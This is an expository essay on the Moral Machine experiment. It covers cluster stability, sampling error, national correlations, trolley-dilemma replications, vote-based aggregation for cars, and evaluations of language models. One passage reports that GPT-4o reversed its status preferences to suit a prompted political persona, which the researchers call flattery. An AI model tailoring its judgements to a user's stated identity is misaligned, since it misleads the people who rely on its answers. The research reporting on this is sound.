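Awad and colleagues overstate the result when they write that the Latin American countries are "cleanly separated" within the Southern cluster. Brazil is in the Western cluster, and the Dominican Republic is grouped with France.

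Vida, Damken and Lauscher (2024), in *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences*, looked up the published cluster of every country where one of the website's ten languages is official. Of the 18 Spanish-speaking countries and territories other than Spain and Guam, 17 are in the Southern cluster and one, Nicaragua, is in the Western cluster. Random error is unlikely to have put so many of them in the same cluster.

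The Arabic-speaking world is much more divided. Vida and colleagues list Arabic as an official language in 15 places, of which eight are in the Eastern cluster, five in the Western and two in the Southern. Tunisia is Western while neighbouring Algeria is Southern, and Iraq is Western while Kuwait is Eastern. In the Channel Islands, Jersey is Western and Guernsey is Southern.

French influence also explains less than the original description suggests. Of 14 places where French is an official language, six are in the Southern cluster, seven in the Western and one in the Eastern. The six Southern places include France and four of its overseas territories. Belgium, Switzerland, Canada and Madagascar are all in the Western cluster.

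A country placed in an unexpected cluster may still belong there. Brazilians, for example, may really judge these dilemmas more like Russians than like Argentines. But the match with cultural regions is the main evidence that the clusters are meaningful, so each unexpected placement weakens that evidence a little.

### Did language create the clusters?

To check whether the site's different language versions could have produced the pattern, Awad and colleagues repeated the clustering using only the decisions that visitors made from the pictures, without opening the written description. They report in the article that the same clusters emerged, and note in the supplement that there were "some minimal changes", mostly among countries connected with France.

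This makes it unlikely that a badly translated description created the clusters. However, the second analysis reused many of the same visitor decisions, so its agreement with the first is only weak evidence of stability. It also didn't remove every influence of language. Visitors still saw the instructions in their own language, and news stories and shared links in that language may have determined who came to the site.

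Brazil is in the Western cluster with Portugal and Angola, which also speak Portuguese, but it is surrounded by Spanish-speaking countries in the Southern cluster. Spain is evidence against a simple language effect, because it is Western while nearly all of Spanish-speaking Latin America is Southern. The picture-only check can't show whether Brazilians differ from their neighbours in their values or in how they found the website.

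### How uncertain the small countries are

A country could enter the analysis with as few as 100 respondents, and the smallest sample had 101. If each of them judged two age dilemmas, the country's effect rests on 202 decisions. With the worldwide share of 74.5% in favour of the young, the standard error is:

**2 × √(0.745 × 0.255 / 202) ≈ 0.06**

With a sample this small, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.24 wide (plus or minus 0.12). That is wider than the range in which most countries' age effects lie, about 0.4 to 0.6, so the data can hardly distinguish a weak preference for the young from a strong one.

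The true standard error could be somewhat larger or smaller. Some visitors played more than one session, which adds decisions and could lower it. But if everyone answered both age dilemmas the same way, the second answer would add no information, and the standard error would rise to about 0.09. The effect of social status is probably even less certain, because fewer dilemmas count towards it.

To see how such errors could move a country between clusters, imagine that two clusters differed only in age, with a border at 0.46. A country with a true effect of 0.50 would then end up on the wrong side this often:

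| Respondents | Standard error | Chance of the wrong side |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0.061 | 26% |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | almost none |
| 448,125 | 0.001 | almost none |

The real procedure uses nine attributes, which provide more information but also add more error. Suppose a small country's error on each attribute is as large as one standard deviation between countries. This is plausible for age, where a range of 0.2 suggests a standard deviation of about 0.05. It is also plausible for staying on course, where the standard error is 0.03 with 101 people each judging 13 dilemmas, and the countries span only 0.09.

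The country would then typically be placed 3 units from its true position, because nine squared errors of 1 add up to 9, and the square root of 9 is 3. Two randomly chosen countries are typically about 4.2 units apart, so error could move the smallest country most of the distance that separates a typical pair. With 1,000 respondents, the typical displacement would fall to about 1 unit.

This problem can't affect all 130 countries equally. If they all had about 100 respondents, sampling error alone would spread their age effects over a range of about 0.3, which is wider than the range in the charts, so most samples must be considerably larger. The positions of the United States, Germany and France are secure against sampling error, but it could easily put a small territory such as Guernsey in the wrong cluster.

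Each country has the same weight in the z-scores and in Ward linkage, whatever its sample size. Inaccurate estimates from countries with small samples can therefore shift the cluster centres and affect which cluster countries with larger samples join.

### Could noisy answers have produced the clusters?

Sampling error shifts countries in random directions, but response noise pulls a country's effects towards zero. If visitors from some countries misread the pictures or clicked carelessly more often, those countries would look alike even if their values differed.

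The Southern cluster doesn't fit this explanation. It has a much weaker preference for humans over pets than the other two clusters, but stronger preferences for women, fit people, young people and people of high status. A higher or lower error rate would have shifted all of these preferences in the same direction. Errors could produce the Southern pattern only if visitors made more of them about pets and fewer about everything else, which is hard to believe.

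The correlations between attributes also suggest that countries don't differ mainly in their error rates. If they did, a country with one large effect would tend to have large effects on the other attributes, but 19 of the 36 correlations in the supplement are negative. Sparing humans over pets is the largest effect worldwide, so differences in noise should be especially visible in it. Across countries, however, it has a correlation of only 0.004 with sparing the young and 0.11 with saving more lives.

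Noise is a more plausible explanation for part of the Eastern pattern, since that cluster has weaker preferences for both the young and people of high status. Vida and colleagues found that the nine human effects had an average size of 0.275 in the Western cluster, 0.257 in the Eastern and 0.278 in the Southern. If 10% of Western answers were errors, an Eastern error rate of 12.6% would be enough to explain the lower Eastern average.

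But a difference that small would reduce an age effect of 0.50 only to 0.47, which couldn't account for the much weaker preference for the young that Awad and colleagues report. Noise may therefore exaggerate the distance between the Eastern and Western clusters, but it's unlikely to have created the Eastern or Southern cluster.

### Differences that the clusters hide

Clusters can be stable and still be a poor guide to individual countries. The project's results website rescales each effect so that the country with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* lists these scores for four countries:

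| Country | Cluster | More lives | The young | Higher status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Western | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Mexico | Southern | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| China | Eastern | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Japan | Eastern | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

On these three attributes, China and Japan, which are in the same cluster, are further apart (a Euclidean distance of 0.28) than the United States and Mexico, which are in different clusters (0.19). The United States is much further from China (0.71) and Japan (0.78), so the scores support separating these Eastern countries from the American ones. Mexico's separation from the United States must come mainly from the other six attributes, such as gender and fitness.

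Countries can differ on a preference even when their clusters have the same average. Awad and colleagues found that the preference for pedestrians over passengers was about equally strong in all three clusters, yet individual countries range from about 0 to 0.2. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* reports a survey in which Japanese respondents had a much stronger preference for protecting pedestrians than British respondents. The researchers considered this consistent with the Moral Machine's division between West and East. But the cluster averages don't differ on this attribute, so the result is better understood as a difference between two countries.

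For a carmaker or regulator interested in Japan, the Japanese estimates and their margins of error would be more useful than the Eastern average. The clusters might still help with countries that have very little data, but those countries are also the most likely to be in the wrong cluster.

### Later studies that adopted the clusters

No independent test of the clusters' stability seems to have been published. Researchers who used the clusters later generally took them as given. *Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma*, by Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, compared Eastern, Southern and Western regions across 45 countries. In all three regions, people judged a sacrifice differently when it required physical force. For the Eastern and Southern regions, it remained unclear whether this effect depended on the person's intention. The study didn't test whether each country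 belongs in its assigned cluster.

Vida and colleagues ran a new hierarchical clustering with Ward linkage on language models' answers in ten languages. For people, however, they used the original clusters and assigned each language to the cluster containing most of its countries. They warn that such broad cultural categories may be noisy and may hide differences within them.

### How to test stability directly

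The Moral Machine's public data would allow a direct test. A researcher could draw a new sample of respondents from each country's existing ones, keeping each person's answers together and allowing the same person to appear more than once. The researcher would then recalculate the nine effects and the z-scores, build a new tree, cut it into three clusters, and repeat all of this perhaps 1,000 times.

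For each of the 8,385 pairs of countries, the result would be the share of runs that put both in the same cluster. If France and Hungary shared a cluster in 98% of runs, their surprising connection would at least be a stable feature of the data. The split between Jersey and Guernsey would mean little if they were together in half the runs. With three clusters of equal size, two countries would share a cluster in about a third of runs by chance.

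This method somewhat understates how stable the clusters are, because the new samples add random error to estimates that already contain some. It would also help to split each country's respondents into two random halves and cluster the countries separately on each half. The adjusted Rand index, which *Morality is Contextual* uses to compare groupings of scenarios, could measure how well the two results agree. It equals 1 when two groupings are identical and averages 0 when they agree only by chance.

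The researcher should also change the settings one at a time. They could raise the minimum sample from 100 respondents to 1,000 or 5,000, replace Ward linkage with average linkage or K-means, omit the z-scores, leave out one attribute, or cut the tree into two, four or five clusters. If the Latin American countries stayed together throughout but the rest of the Southern cluster broke up, the evidence would support a Latin American pattern rather than a Southern one.

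Two countries may look alike because the site attracted similar people in both, and resampling can't detect this. If nearly all visitors from both countries were young, English-speaking graduates, every new sample would have the same bias, and the countries could stay together in every run. Detecting the bias would require new surveys with recruited participants, which could start with a few countries whose placements are surprising. For example, the published clusters imply that representative samples of Brazilians should answer more like Russians than like Mexicans.

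## Whether country differences have the causes proposed

A reliable difference between two countries still needs an explanation. Awad and colleagues looked for one by correlating each country's Moral Machine preferences with national measures such as income, inequality and the rule of law. They also presented these correlations as evidence that the volunteers' answers were sound, so the correlations matter even to readers who aren't interested in why countries differ.

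### Seven national correlations

Each coefficient below is a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings of the same countries match:

| National measure | Moral Machine result | Correlation | Countries | Pairs in the expected order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Sparing more lives | 0.50 | 87 | 67% |
| Individualism | Sparing the young | 0.43 | 87 | 65% |
| Income per person | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.34 | 110 | 62% |
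| Rule of law | Sparing people who cross legally | 0.30 | 122 | 60% |
| Income inequality | Sparing people of higher status | 0.41 | 98 | 64% |
| Women's health and survival | Sparing women | 0.29 | 104 | 60% |
| Cultural distance from the United States | Distance from American answers | 0.49 | 72 | 67% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the coefficients that assumes both measures follow a bell curve. It gives the chance that, of two randomly chosen countries, the one with the higher national score also has the higher Moral Machine result. Guessing would give 50%. For example, someone who knew only which of two countries had the stronger rule of law could correctly predict which was harder on jaywalkers about six times in ten.

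The measure of women's health combines the ratio of female to male life expectancy with the sex ratio at birth, which shows where parents abort or kill girls. Cultural distance comes from the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes.

Awad and colleagues suggest a reason for most of the links. Collectivist cultures stress respect for older people, which could weaken the preference for the young. Where societies devalue women's lives less, respondents may see men as more expendable. They offer two explanations for the link with inequality. People who encounter inequality every day may come to value the rich more. Alternatively, egalitarian norms may influence both how much inequality a country tolerates and whom its people would save, without inequality itself affecting that choice.

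They also argued that the link between institutions and tolerance of jaywalkers limits how far other countries can adopt the German ethics rules. That argument requires only that countries differ, whatever the cause. The cause matters for predicting the preferences of a country with no data, or for knowing whether legal reform would make people less tolerant of jaywalkers.

### Do the correlations show that the data are sound?

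Random clicking would have produced correlations close to zero, so the answers must contain some information about countries. However, any error shared by all countries would not affect the correlations.

If the site exaggerated the preference for the young by 0.2 in every country, the correlation between that preference and individualism would still be 0.43. The national comparisons therefore can't confirm the worldwide effects, such as the 0.49 for age.

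The type of person who visited may also vary with the national statistics. Suppose the effect of gender has a standard deviation of 0.06 between countries, which fits its range of about 0 to 0.3. A correlation of 0.29 then means that when women's health is one standard deviation better, the preference for women is about 0.017 stronger. Men spared female characters about 6 percentage points less often than women did, so a 15-point fall in men's share of visitors would have about the same effect:

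**2 × 0.06 × 0.15 = 0.018**

A fall that large for every standard deviation seems unlikely, so the balance of men and women probably explains only part of the link. Other differences between visitors could explain more of it.

Sampling error causes a particular problem for the correlation with cultural distance. Random error in a country's nine effects tends to move it away from the United States, whatever its true position. Take two countries that are both truly 2 units from the United States. If error typically displaces a country with about 100 respondents by 3 units, as estimated earlier for the smallest samples, its measured distance will typically be:

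**√(2² + 3²) ≈ 3.6**

A country with 1,000 respondents and a typical displacement of 1 unit will appear only about 2.2 units away. If culturally distant countries also tended to have fewer respondents, some of the 0.49 would come from their smaller samples. Repeating the calculation with only countries with several thousand respondents would test this.

Sampling error has the opposite effect on the other six correlations. It makes the ranking of countries on a single preference less accurate, which usually weakens the correlation, so the true correlations could be stronger than the published ones.

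### How ten countries can count as one

The published p-values are small, at most 0.0025, but they were calculated as if each country were independent evidence. Neighbouring countries often share a language, a religion, a climate and a legal tradition. If they also give similar answers, the similarity may come from their shared history.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether drinking coffee makes people more willing to save women. People in ten countries in one region drink coffee and strongly favour saving women, while people in ten countries in another region drink tea and favour saving women only slightly. If the 20 countries were independent of one another, the probability that the ten strongest preferences would all fall in the coffee-drinking countries by chance would be 1 in 184,756.

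Now suppose that each region was a single kingdom until recently, and that its ten countries inherited both their favourite drink and their attitude to women from that kingdom. The researcher then has two independent observations instead of 20. The coffee drinkers would have the stronger preference half the time by chance alone.

Real neighbours are rarely identical. If *r* is the correlation between countries in the same region, *n* of them tell a researcher as much about the average of such regions as this number of independent countries:

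**Effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Ten countries count as one independent country when *r*, the correlation between them, is 1, as 1.8 when it is 0.5, and as 5.3 when it is 0.1. With *r* at 0.5, a hundred countries would count as fewer than two. For a correlation between two measures, this loss of information is serious only if both measures cluster by region, but wealth, institutions and culture usually do.

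Latin American countries are among the most unequal in the world, and most of them belong to the Southern cluster, which strongly favours high-status characters. Inequality may be the reason, but much of Latin America also shares the Spanish language, Catholicism and a colonial past, any of which could explain the preference. A simple correlation would treat each country as independent evidence despite this shared background.

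The stronger correlations can remain significant with more overlap between countries. A coefficient of 0.50 would still be significant at the 5% level if the 87 countries were equivalent to only 16 independent ones. The correlation with the rule of law would need 44 out of 122, and the one with women's health 47 out of 104. The links with individualism are therefore the most trustworthy. They don't confirm each other independently, though, because the preferences for more lives and for the young tend to go together.

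Awad and colleagues report that their results hold in regressions that control for several other national characteristics. This helps address rival explanations based on those characteristics. But ordinary regression still treats each country as independent, so it overstates the evidence if neighbouring countries share influences that the controls leave out.

### Relational mobility and the trolley problems

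The clearest reanalysis of this problem concerns the link that Awad and colleagues found between relational mobility, the ease of changing friends and partners, and acceptance of the sacrifice in the three trolley dilemmas. The table gives the correlations, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Dilemma | 23 countries with data | Six Asian countries |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.85) | 0.95 (0.59 to 0.99) |
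| Loop | 0.56 (0.20 to 0.79) | 0.83 (0.05 to 0.98) |
| Footbridge | 0.64 (0.32 to 0.83) | 0.93 (0.50 to 0.99) |

The links between relational mobility and acceptance of sacrifice remained after the researchers controlled for individualism, national income and religiosity, but they were mostly due to the Asian countries. The non-Asian countries clustered together, with high levels of both.

The correlations within Asia give the theory some support, because a simple contrast between Asia and everywhere else can't produce them. But six countries is a small sample, and some of them may be closely related to one another.

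The proposed explanation is that a bad reputation does more harm where friends are hard to replace. Awad and colleagues point out that the opposite is also plausible, because people in a fluid society have to compete to be chosen as friends and partners and so might worry more about looking untrustworthy. The data fit the first explanation better, though earlier experiments had shown the loss of trust only in Western societies with high relational mobility.

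### What changed in the reanalysis

Scott Claessens, Thanos Kyritsis and Quentin Atkinson reanalysed the trolley data, adding countries with small samples and accounting for the geographic and linguistic closeness of countries and for error in the relational mobility scores. The link with relational mobility grew stronger in Footbridge and disappeared in the other two dilemmas.

Two of the three critics, Claessens and Kyritsis, describe a model of this kind in a later paper, *Partner choice does not predict prosociality across countries* (2022). They measured geographic closeness by the distance between capitals, and linguistic closeness by how closely related two countries' languages are and how many people speak each one. They gave each country its own baseline and assumed that close countries have similar baselines. If people in two neighbouring countries reject a sacrifice, part of the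 agreement is attributed to what neighbours generally have in common, and only the rest can count as evidence for relational mobility.

The relational mobility scores also come from a survey, of 16,939 people in 39 countries (about 430 per country), so they contain error. Treating such scores as exact usually makes a real link look weaker than it is. Allowing for the error may therefore have helped strengthen the result for Footbridge, but the two analyses differ in too many ways to be sure.

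Relational mobility may still matter in Switch and Loop, even though the alternative analysis found no link there. With only a few dozen countries, a model that discounts agreement between neighbours has few independent comparisons left and can easily miss a moderate effect. But the original claim was that the link held in all three dilemmas, and a reasonable alternative analysis did not support that.

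### What the reply conceded

In their reply, Awad and colleagues accepted this result as plausible because of earlier experiments. The experiments that had found that people think less of someone who endorses a sacrifice all included Footbridge or a similar case, such as killing a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group of people in hiding. Two studies had used only Switch and found no such effect, and the team knew of none that used Loop.

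The concession makes the theory narrower but more coherent. If only the Footbridge sacrifice damages a person's reputation, relational mobility should predict answers only to Footbridge. Awad and colleagues caution that both Switch studies had North American participants, and that people in Asia may judge the Switch sacrifice differently.

This leaves the differences between countries in Switch and Loop unexplained. Awad and colleagues originally saw no need for a second cultural variable, since relational mobility seemed to account for all three dilemmas. They later acknowledged that one might exist, that perhaps nobody had measured it yet, and that finding it would probably take new analyses and new national statistics.

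They also related the disagreement to multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every reasonable combination of analytical choices and report how the results vary, but they did not carry one out. A small version might include or omit each of four steps: excluding small countries, and allowing for geographic closeness, linguistic closeness, and error in the relational mobility scores. That would give 16 analyses of each dilemma. The original study and the reanalysis, which differ on all four choices, are only two of the 16.

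Without the other 14 analyses, nobody can tell which choice removed the link in Switch and Loop. It was most likely the allowance for related countries, because the original result depended so much on Asia, but adding the smaller countries might also have contributed. The missing analyses would be easy to run because the team published the complete dataset. The published data also made the reanalysis possible, since the critics used countries that the original article had left out.

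Claessens and Kyritsis then tested a broader prediction, that people behave more cooperatively where they can freely choose their partners (high relational mobility). They preregistered their predictions and used two existing surveys, one with 27,125 people in 27 countries and the other with 54,728 people in 32. After they controlled for environmental threats, traditional farming methods and the closeness between countries, relational mobility was positively linked only to altruism and to trust in people of another religion. It was not positively linked to reciprocity, collective action or moral judgements of cheating.

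In the first survey, the link between relational mobility and general trust was close to zero, but it became clearly negative once the researchers controlled for environment and farming. Earlier research had found a positive link. More than half of the 27 countries were in Western Europe or North America, which left little variation to study, and neither survey included trolley problems. The study therefore doesn't refute the Footbridge result, but it shows how much a national correlation can depend on the other variables in the model.

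### Why the order of the dilemmas is more secure

Most of these problems don't affect the ranking of Switch, Loop and Footbridge, which was the same in all 42 countries. The same visitors judged all three dilemmas, so the comparison is within each country, and national wealth or language can't by itself produce the gap between dilemmas.

Similarities between related countries still matter for the claim that the order is universal, because ten similar countries provide less evidence than ten unrelated ones. Of the 42 countries, 24 are in Europe and none is in Africa. But the list also includes China, India, Turkey, Brazil and Vietnam, so a single shared regional history is unlikely to explain the order.

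The order also appeared in a separate project, *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018), which replicated published psychology experiments across many samples and settings. According to the summary by Awad and colleagues, its trolley data cover 19 countries. Acceptance was higher in Switch than in Loop in 17 of them, significantly so in 11, and slightly higher in Loop in the other two. The larger gap between Loop and Footbridge was significant in 16 of the 19.

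The two reversals are weak evidence against the order, because the median sample in those countries was only 39 people per dilemma. Suppose the true rates were the averages from the 42-country study, 81% for Switch and 72% for Loop, and that different people judged each dilemma. With 39 people per dilemma, the standard error of the difference is:

**√((0.81 × 0.19 + 0.72 × 0.28) / 39) ≈ 0.095**

A true gap of 9 percentage points would then appear reversed about 17% of the time. Repeating this calculation with the typical sample sizes of the other countries gives one or two expected reversals among the 19, so the two observed are not surprising.

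Awad and colleagues found that the gap between Switch and Loop varied a good deal among countries with small samples but converged on a similar value as the samples grew, so most of that variation was probably sampling error. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among the countries with large samples, where sampling error is small, so it may reflect culture. This fits the reanalysis, in which relational mobility predicted only Footbridge.

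Some claims about how particular countries differ have held up better than others. In one earlier study, Russians accepted all three sacrifices less often than a group of Americans, Canadians and Britons, but a larger survey found no such difference between Russians and Americans. Studies have repeatedly found that people in China accept sacrifices less often than people in the United States, and the 42-country data show the same difference. But comparing these two countries exaggerates the contrast between East and West, because Americans are among the most accepting Westerners and the Chinese are among the least accepting Asians.

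### Personal force and intention in 45 countries

Switch and Footbridge differ in two main ways. In Footbridge, the death is the means of saving the five instead of a side effect, and the bystander has to push someone with their own strength. In *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (2022), Bago, Kovacs and colleagues tested whether these features matter across cultures by repeating two experiments that Joshua Greene and colleagues published in 2009. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance.

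The team collected answers from 27,502 people in 45 countries and grouped the countries into the Moral Machine's three clusters. Each participant judged one trolley dilemma and one dilemma that had the same structure but involved a speedboat and people drowning at sea. They rated the sacrifice from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 9 (completely acceptable).

In the first experiment, the dilemmas differed in whether the sacrifice required personal force. In the trolley version, force lowered the average rating by 0.85 points in the Eastern cluster, 1.10 in the Southern and 0.59 in the Western. Ratings also fell in every cluster in the speedboat version. The evidence was strong throughout, with Bayes factors above 10, meaning that the data were more than ten times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't.

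The second experiment examined whether personal force matters more when the death is a means of saving the others. The table gives the additional fall in the trolley ratings:

| Cluster | Participants | Additional fall in rating | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 2,971 | 1.23 | about 150 billion |
| Southern | 690 | 1.00 | 9.4 |
| Eastern | 323 | −0.11 | 0.6 |

The results do not establish that only Westerners combine the two features in this way. The Southern estimate is almost as large as the Western one and falls just short of the threshold for strong evidence. The Eastern estimate is close to zero, but a Bayes factor of 0.6 barely favours either an effect or no effect. The study planned for 1,800 participants per cluster, but only the Western cluster reached that number.

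The samples shrank because the researchers excluded 80.6% of the participants from the main analysis. The most common reason was familiarity with moral dilemmas, which applied to 52.7% of all participants. Others failed attention checks, found the material confusing or reported technical problems. Excluding people who already know the trolley problem seems sensible, but it may remove many of the better-educated participants.

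Bago and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the familiar participants included. In the trolley dilemma, the evidence for the interaction became strong in the Southern cluster but stayed inconclusive in the Eastern cluster. With no exclusions, it was strong in the Eastern cluster too. In the speedboat dilemma, the evidence was strong only in the Western cluster, regardless of the exclusions. The effect of personal force is more secure, since it appeared in both dilemmas and all three clusters at every level of exclusion. In an exploratory comparison, people in every cluster also judged a sacrifice less acceptable when the death was a means instead of a side effect.

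The study was less successful at explaining cultural differences. Bago and colleagues expected the combination of force and intention to matter more in collectivist countries, where earlier research suggested that people feel guilt and shame more intensely. The results for national collectivism were inconclusive, with Bayes factors of 1.2 in the trolley dilemma and 0.9 in the speedboat dilemma, and so were the results for participants' own individualism and collectivism. Two of the tests gave moderate support when the researchers dropped all exclusions, but they had not planned that analysis and advise caution.

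They also tested whether people in collectivist countries were generally less willing to accept a sacrifice, and found no evidence of this. This test is the closest comparison with the Moral Machine's strongest national correlation, the 0.50 between individualism and saving more lives. The two differ because participants in the trolley dilemmas judge whether someone may actively kill one person to save several, while a Moral Machine car sometimes saves the larger group by staying on course.

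Among individual participants, however, those who scored high on vertical individualism, an outlook that values competition and status, were more willing to accept the sacrifice. A trait can therefore be related to moral judgements among individuals but not between countries, or the reverse.

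## What goes wrong when the results are used to design or test AI

In *Crowdsourcing Moral Machines*, Awad and colleagues wrote that the site's answers are not sufficient to inform the programming of cars. Three years earlier, three members of the team had helped to build a system that used those answers to choose whom a car should spare. Researchers have since used the results mostly to evaluate language models. Some measure how much a model's choices differ from the average visitor's, and others check whether a model's choices vary between countries as much as visitors' choices did.

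### A vote among 1.3 million models

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed letting society vote on ethical decisions, because even ethicists can't agree on principles for a programmer to write down. There is no time to hold a vote when a car's brakes fail, so their system predicts the votes from answers people gave in advance. They used 18,254,285 comparisons by 1,303,778 Moral Machine visitors.

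The system first fits a scoring formula to each visitor. It describes an outcome with 23 numbers: the number of each of the 20 character types, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they are crossing legally.

**Score = weight 1 × feature 1 + … + weight 23 × feature 23**

The further apart the scores of two outcomes, the more likely the visitor is to choose the higher-scoring one. The fitting procedure looks for the weights that make the visitor's answers most probable. The system then averages all 1.3 million sets of weights into one. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the averaged weights and picks the one with the highest score. The researchers intended this only as a last resort, for when the car can't avoid the accident and the law doesn't settle what it should do.

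The system does not count votes when it makes a decision. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that once a single model of this kind represents the public, most common voting rules would pick the model's highest-scoring outcome anyway. The proof covers any rule that treats all options alike and never makes a winning option lose because voters ranked it higher. Whose views prevail therefore depends on how individual preferences are averaged into the model.

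To test this step, the researchers compared the averaged model with votes sampled from the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two picked the same winner 98.2% of the time with two outcomes and 95.1% with ten. The averaging therefore loses little information, but both results come from the same fitted models, so they can agree and both be wrong if those models misrepresent the visitors. The researchers acknowledge that they couldn't check the individual models this way, because nobody knows how the 1.3 million visitors would have voted on a new dilemma.

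The individual models are doubtful because visitors answered only about 14 dilemmas each on average, while the formula has 22 independent weights (excluding the total number of characters, which follows from the 20 separate counts). Many different sets of weights would usually reproduce all 14 answers. In a simulation with 20 features, the system found the right winner 74.6% of the time when each voter had made 30 comparisons and 88.2% when each had made 100. The researchers agree that 14 may be too few and point to the later model by Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, which uses other visitors' answers to help estimate each person's weights.

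They also expected much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out in the average. Random errors do cancel to some extent, but they also affect how much influence each person has. In this kind of model, a visitor who answers consistently tends to get large weights and one who wavers gets small ones. Suppose one visitor has a weight of 2 in favour of the young and two others have weights of 0.5 in favour of the older group:

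**(2 − 0.5 − 0.5) / 3 = 0.33**

The averaged weight favours the young, so the car would follow one visitor's preference over that of two others. The AMCE can go against a majority because it, too, mixes the direction of preferences with their strength.

Averaging can't recover information the site didn't record. The voters are volunteers who had no way to ask for equal treatment, so the system has a weight for female characters even if most of the public would want it to be zero. The formula is also a plain sum, so it can make the same kind of errors that Agrawal and colleagues found in their additive model.

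Noothigattu and colleagues concede that basing such a decision on gender or profession is contentious, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of harm. A real car might have to choose between a likely minor injury and a small risk of death, and the averaged weights can't be used to compare them.

*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) applies a standard philosophical defence of unrealistic dilemmas to the Moral Machine. According to this defence, the contrast between people's answers to two similar cases is what matters, and it can be informative even if neither case would ever happen. This is a reasonable defence of the site as psychology. It helps a programmer much less, because a car has to act in the situation it is in, where outcomes are uncertain, and the dilemmas left out that uncertainty.

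### What averaging does to a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied the averaging step in a simple population with a majority and a minority. When the two groups disagree, the minority gets its way in a smaller proportion of those cases than its share of the population, even if everyone reports their preferences honestly. The shortfall grows as the groups disagree more.

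A geometric example shows why. Draw each group's weights as an arrow, with both arrows the same length, so that a wider angle between them means more disagreement. The averaged weights form a third arrow that lies between the two. If dilemmas are spread evenly in all directions, a minority of 30% fares as follows:

| Angle between the groups | Dilemmas on which they disagree | Share of those the minority wins |
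|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% |

Whether this is unfair depends on how often the groups have to decide together. In a single decision, most people accept that the majority wins. Over thousands of accidents, a group that loses nearly every time has a stronger complaint, especially if its members are also the ones who die.

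Dishonest reporting makes matters worse. Suppose the system caps every weight at 1. On one feature, a 70% majority has a mild preference of 0.2 and the 30% minority has a strong opposing preference of 1. With honest reports, the average is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 1 = −0.16, so the minority wins. If the majority exaggerates its preference to 1, the average becomes 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and the minority can't respond because it is already at the cap. Feffer and colleagues looked for stable situations, in which neither group could gain by changing its report. These don't always exist, but when they do, the majority wins every contested case. Moral Machine visitors had no reason to exaggerate because no car used their answers, but people who knew that cars would use them might exaggerate.

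*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested several voting rules on Moral Machine data grouped by country. The countries usually had very similar preferences in randomly chosen dilemmas, so the researchers had to select cases with high disagreement. In those cases, the averaged model performed much like approval voting, where the option that most voters approve of wins. The researchers took this as a sign that averaging favours majority opinion. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly in dilemmas where countries disagree. Individuals within a country may disagree much more than the national averages do.

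### Scoring chatbots against the average visitor

Takemoto (2023), in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*, gave the dilemmas as text to four language models. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of Llama 2 each received 50,000 dilemmas, and GPT-4 received 10,000. Takemoto calculated the nine AMCEs for each model and measured their Euclidean distance from the human ones. The two GPT models were closest to people and PaLM 2 was furthest away. Like people, most of the models preferred to save humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but several of their preferences were stronger than people's. Takemoto suggested that language models may make more "uncompromising" decisions than people.

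Models' preferences look stronger than people's partly because of how the two are compared. The human AMCE for age is 0.49 because visitors spared the older group in about a quarter of their choices. A single model that always followed the majority would spare the young every time and have an AMCE of 1. It would differ from the human figure by 0.51, slightly more than a model that ignored age (0.49). To match the human figure, a model would have to let the younger group die in about a quarter of the age dilemmas, and it's hard to see why anyone would want a car to do that.

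The distance also needs a baseline. A program that flipped a coin in every dilemma would have nine AMCEs of zero, so its distance from the human effects would be:

**√(0.58² + 0.51² + 0.49² + 0.35² + 0.35² + 0.16² + 0.12² + 0.10² + 0.06²) ≈ 1.07**

*Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* reports distances from human preferences of 0.85 for GPT-4o, 1.02 for GPT-3.5 and 1.23 for Llama 2. By this measure, GPT-3.5 was barely closer to people than choosing at random would be, and Llama 2 was further away.

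The persona study mainly tested how a model's answers change when the prompt gives it an identity, such as a religious person, someone with a PhD or a conservative. Political identity made the most striking difference. GPT-4o's answers as a conservative and as a progressive were 0.48 apart, whereas the human respondents differed little by politics. GPT-4o favoured saving people of high status when answering as a conservative and people of low status when answering as a progressive, a reversal that did not occur in any of the human groups. The researchers suggest that the model was adjusting to the politics it had been given, a form of flattery. A prompt that says only to be "a progressive person" may also lead the model to answer as a caricature, while many of the real visitors had placed themselves near the political centre.

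### A test that a model could pass without reading

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that the program used to generate Takemoto's dilemmas followed the Moral Machine's rules about which characters could face each other but didn't balance the order of the answers. In about three quarters of the relevant dilemmas, "Case 1" favoured the larger group, the pets, the elderly, people of high status, the fit or the men, and "Case 2" favoured their opposites.

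Imagine a program that always answers "Case 1" without reading the dilemma. The larger group would be on the favoured side in 6,256 cases and the smaller one in 2,086, which gives an apparent AMCE of:

**(6,256 − 2,086) / 8,342 = 0.50**

The human average marginal component effect (AMCE) for saving more lives is 0.51. The same empty strategy produces an effect of about 0.5, positive or negative, on each of the six character attributes.

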